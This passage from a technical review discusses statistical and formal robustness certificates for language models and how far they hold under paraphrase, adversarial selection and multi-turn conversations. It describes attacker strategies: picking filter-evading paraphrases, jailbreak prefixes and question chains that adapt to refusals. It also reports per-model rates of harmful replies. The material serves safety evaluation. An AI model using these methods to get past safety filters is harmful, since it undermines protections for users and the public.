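However, a condition on the average allows errors. If p is 90% and τ is 5 percentage points, a classifier can mislabel 150 of 1,000 generated texts and still count as robust. An attacker who finds one of the 150 can use it every time. The condition rules out every error only when p − τ is 100%. A worst-case version would require knowing the correct label of every text in S′, which is feasible for a finite set of templates but not for free rewriting.

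### Declared lists of rewordings

Under the scheme in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, the user supplies two finite lists for each text x, one of edited versions that keep the meaning and one of edited versions that change it. A program computes the embedding of every text on the two lists. As before, R_inv is the distance from x to the farthest text on the first list, and R_sig is the distance to the nearest text on the second. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, then verifies the arithmetic.

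The guarantee concerns decisions that depend on similarity, such as whether a search engine should return a document d for a query x. If all embeddings have length 1, replacing x with a listed rewording x′ changes the similarity by at most the distance between the two embeddings:

|E(x)·d − E(x′)·d| ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ R_inv.

If the similarity exceeds the search engine's threshold by more than R_inv, the engine returns the document for every rewording on the list.

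Extending the first list can only weaken this guarantee, because R_inv is a maximum. Suppose the listed rewordings lie at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 from x, so R_inv is 0.3. Adding one at 0.1 leaves R_inv unchanged, but adding one at 0.5 raises it to 0.5, so a document whose similarity is 0.4 above the threshold loses its guarantee. Similarly, R_sig is a minimum, so extending the second list can only narrow the gap between the two distances.

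An auditor can therefore add to either list without creating false assurance. But for the same reason, a user gets the strongest-looking certificate by listing only a few easy rewordings. In the paper's tests on 209 short questions, the gap was positive for only 30% of the questions with one encoder and 20% with another. The next table shows how much the 30% figure changes when the lists contain only certain kinds of edit.

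| Edits that keep the meaning | Edits that change the meaning | Questions with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals, punctuation | Swapped names | 97% |
| Synonyms | Swapped names | 91% |
| Spacing, capitals, punctuation | Negation | 87% |
| Full paraphrases | Swapped names | 85% |
| Full paraphrases | One changed detail, such as a date | 45% |
| All kinds | All kinds | 30% |

For paragraphs of about 110 tokens, the gap was positive in all 64 cases with the first encoder and in 63 with the second. This is hard to reconcile with Michail and colleagues' finding that embedding models did worse on paragraphs than on single sentences when only one sentence had changed. The median gap with the first encoder was 0.39 in squared distance, so for half of the paragraphs, every meaning-changing edit lowered the cosine similarity with the original to about 0.8 or less. Changing a word or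 two out of 110 would rarely do that, so the edits probably changed much more of the text.

The proof covers the listed texts, whose embeddings the program has already computed, so it could have compared each one with the document directly. The paper states that the scheme assumes a "paraphrase oracle", meaning that the texts on the first list keep the meaning, which Lean cannot check. The bound is also of little use for rewordings that are not on the list. Paraphrasing a short question changed the ten best-matching documents in 81% to 85% of cases, and a bound computed from 70% of the paraphrases could hardly predict which of the others would change them.

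### Sampling from a paraphrase generator

Instead of listing rewordings, a designer can take a paraphrase generator, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and bound how often its paraphrases change the label. Suppose this happens for a share ρ of the paraphrases it produces from x. Then n independent paraphrases all keep the label with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. If a test of n paraphrases finds no change of label, it follows with 95% confidence that

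ρ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 paraphrases the limit is 0.99%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

The bound holds for any classifier, however large, and needs no formal definition of meaning. It also avoids the circularity of defining a full perturbation set, since a person only has to recognise a paraphrase, not describe all of them. But it assumes independent draws and applies only to this generator. If the generator never produces passive sentences, for instance, the test doesn't measure robustness to them.

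*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to audit models that learn from transcripts of debates between other models. For example, training a model to judge whether code works might make it worse at judging whether the code is secure. The auditor first searches for a paraphrase of the security question that reveals such a loss. If the search finds none, the auditor draws new paraphrases and updates the bound after each one.

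The bound stays valid whenever the auditor decides to stop, unlike an ordinary confidence interval. However, a single failure reduces the guaranteed share of successes to zero. If the sample size is fixed in advance, the standard Clopper–Pearson method still limits the failure rate to about 1.6% after one failure in 300 draws. If the auditor uses several generators, the weakest of their bounds holds for all of them, and for any mixture of them, at the same confidence level.

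Average accuracy is a poor substitute for such a test. In the audit's experiments, models trained on misleading transcripts answered the untrained questions more accurately than models trained on honest ones, but they had also got worse on more of the paraphrases the auditor found. *Say It Another Way* (2025) points out that paraphrasing can correct some answers and spoil others, with little change in the average. In *FormInv* (2026), GPT-4o reworded 103 mathematical theorems without changing their logical content. Nine models had accuracies of 86% to 96% but scored 54% to 84% for consistency across the rewordings.

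### An attacker who picks the worst paraphrase

A filter with a low failure rate stops typical paraphrases, but an attacker can choose one that it misses. Suppose a generator can produce a million equally likely paraphrases of a harmful request, and 1,000 of them get past the filter. The failure rate is 0.1%, so a test of 300 random paraphrases finds no failures about 74% of the time. The test then correctly bounds the failure rate at 1%, but an attacker who knows one of the 1,000 gets past the filter every time. An attacker who doesn't know one can keep trying. If the failure rate is 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds.

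Wang, Shi and colleagues calculate how much their guarantee weakens when the paraphrases come from a different source. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. If the new source is at distance r from the audited one, the guaranteed share of successes falls by r, so a guarantee of 99% becomes 89% when r is 0.1. An attacker who always sends the same text also counts as a source. If the audited generator produces that text once in a million draws, r is 0.999999 and no guarantee remains. The audit does not estimate r, so anyone who applies the bound to another source has to justify a value separately.

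Even without an attacker, the distribution of generated paraphrases can change if the text that reaches a system is already a paraphrase. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) studies a method that outputs a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The method scores answers using m paraphrases of the input, and it assumes that the paraphrase generator produces the same distribution whether it starts from a text or from a paraphrase of it. If the two distributions differ by up to ε in total variation, the guaranteed probability falls by up to mε. With ten paraphrases and an ε of 0.02, a 90% guarantee could drop to 70%.

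Random typos and formatting changes raise the same problem. Zhou and colleagues bound how far such changes move a model's output. One version of their limit is

C + √(Vm/φ),

where C limits the average shift, V its variance, m is the number of texts and φ is the permitted chance of failure. For one text and a 1% chance of failure, the limit is the average shift plus ten standard deviations. As noted earlier, the guarantee covers random edits, not one that someone selects.

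*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a language model on randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. The original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once more than k of its characters have changed. The new one allows the attack to still work in a small share ε of the altered copies. This is more realistic, but ε is estimated from earlier attacks, and a new attack may succeed more often.

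### Statistical certificates for prompts and conversations

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that practical certificates for language models have to be statistical, because there are so many possible inputs that some will always cause failures. Their programming language describes a distribution of prompts, much as a transformation language describes a set of strings. A program draws independent prompts from the distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson method bounds the rate of bad replies. In one test, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when prompts tried to extract it.

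Other certificates treat the model's own randomness separately from changes to the prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and bound the probability of a harmful reply. Ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero if no sampled reply is harmful. They instead explore replies token by token, favouring continuations that look harmful, and add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. This total cannot exceed the true probability, because unexplored replies can only add to it. Given a judge of what is harmful, the lower bound is certain, but it applies to only one wording of the prompt.

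*BEAVER* (2025) combines the two approaches by computing bounds that hold with certainty for each prompt and then sampling 300 prompts per task. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in an adversarial privacy test were risky for each of five models.

Extending such estimates to conversations requires a model of how users respond to each reply, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues provide several simple ones. For each of 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, they collected 100 related questions and linked those with similar embeddings. They then drew conversations in several ways:

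- random questions, some with a jailbreak prefix (a standard text meant to get past a model's safety training)
- a chain of linked questions that ends close to the harmful goal
- a chain that tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal

For each goal and method, GPT-4o judged whether any reply in each of 50 sampled conversations revealed the harmful information. The table gives 95% intervals for the probability of such a reply on the cybercrime goals. Each limit is the median over the goals.

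| Model | Random questions | Chain ending near the goal | Chain that adapts to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |

With only 50 conversations, the intervals are wide. Even when none of the 50 is harmful, the method gives an interval of 0 to 7.1%. The result also depends on how the conversations arise. Claude Sonnet 4 looks fairly safe against random questions but much less so against linked ones.

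Sampling can show that a model is vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the messages. If at least 72.1% of randomly drawn conversations produce a harmful reply, an attacker who can choose the best conversation succeeds at least that often, so the lower limit of each interval also applies to the worst case. The upper limit does not, because a conversation outside the sample, or outside the distribution, may succeed every time. Sampling therefore cannot show that the model is safe from such an attacker.

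### A language model as the judge of meaning

All these methods require checking that the altered texts have kept their meaning. When there are thousands of texts, researchers usually use a language model for this. A panel of three models checked the declared lists described above. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.887 between any two of them. This shows that the models apply similar standards, but they could share the same mistakes.

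Comparisons with human ratings are less favourable. When Pinneri and Louizos's judge accepted two sentences as equivalent, people rated them as highly similar 64% of the time. A stricter setting raised this to 92%, but the judge then accepted only 6.5% of the similar pairs.

The two kinds of error affect a sampling bound very differently. Wrong acceptances weaken it only slightly. Suppose 300 accepted paraphrases all keep their label, which implies that at most 1% of accepted texts change label. If only 64% of accepted texts are real paraphrases, the rate among those is still at most 1%/0.64, or about 1.6%.

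Wrong rejections can weaken the guarantee far more. If the judge accepts only 6.5% of the generator's real paraphrases, the other 93.5% are never tested, and all of them could change the label. The test can then show only that at most about 94% of the real paraphrases change the label, which is almost no guarantee. These percentages come from a different set of sentences, so they only illustrate the effect. But a strict judge may well reject the unusual wordings that a classifier handles worst.

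Wrongly accepting an edit as meaning-preserving can also hide a mistake. If the edit reverses the correct label and the classifier keeps the old one, the test counts this as a success. A worst-case certificate that covers even one such text guarantees a wrong label for it. *CluCERT* filters altered copies by meaning during certification and reports tighter bounds as a result, but a bound on the vote among all copies does not automatically apply to the copies that remain after filtering.

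Many certificates also need a way to judge the replies. Liu and colleagues compared two detectors of harmful replies on LLaMA-2-7B. When a neural classifier replaced a list of keywords, the bound on staying safe for five turns fell from 36% to 33%, while measured safety under random edits rose from 66% to 70%. Knowing a judge's error rates would make it possible to correct the limits. For example, if GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations, the lower limit of 72.1% for DeepSeek-R1 would fall to 69%. If it missed 20% of harmful ones, the upper limit of 7.1% for Nova Premier would rise to 8.9%. Estimating these error rates requires people to label a sample of the same conversations.
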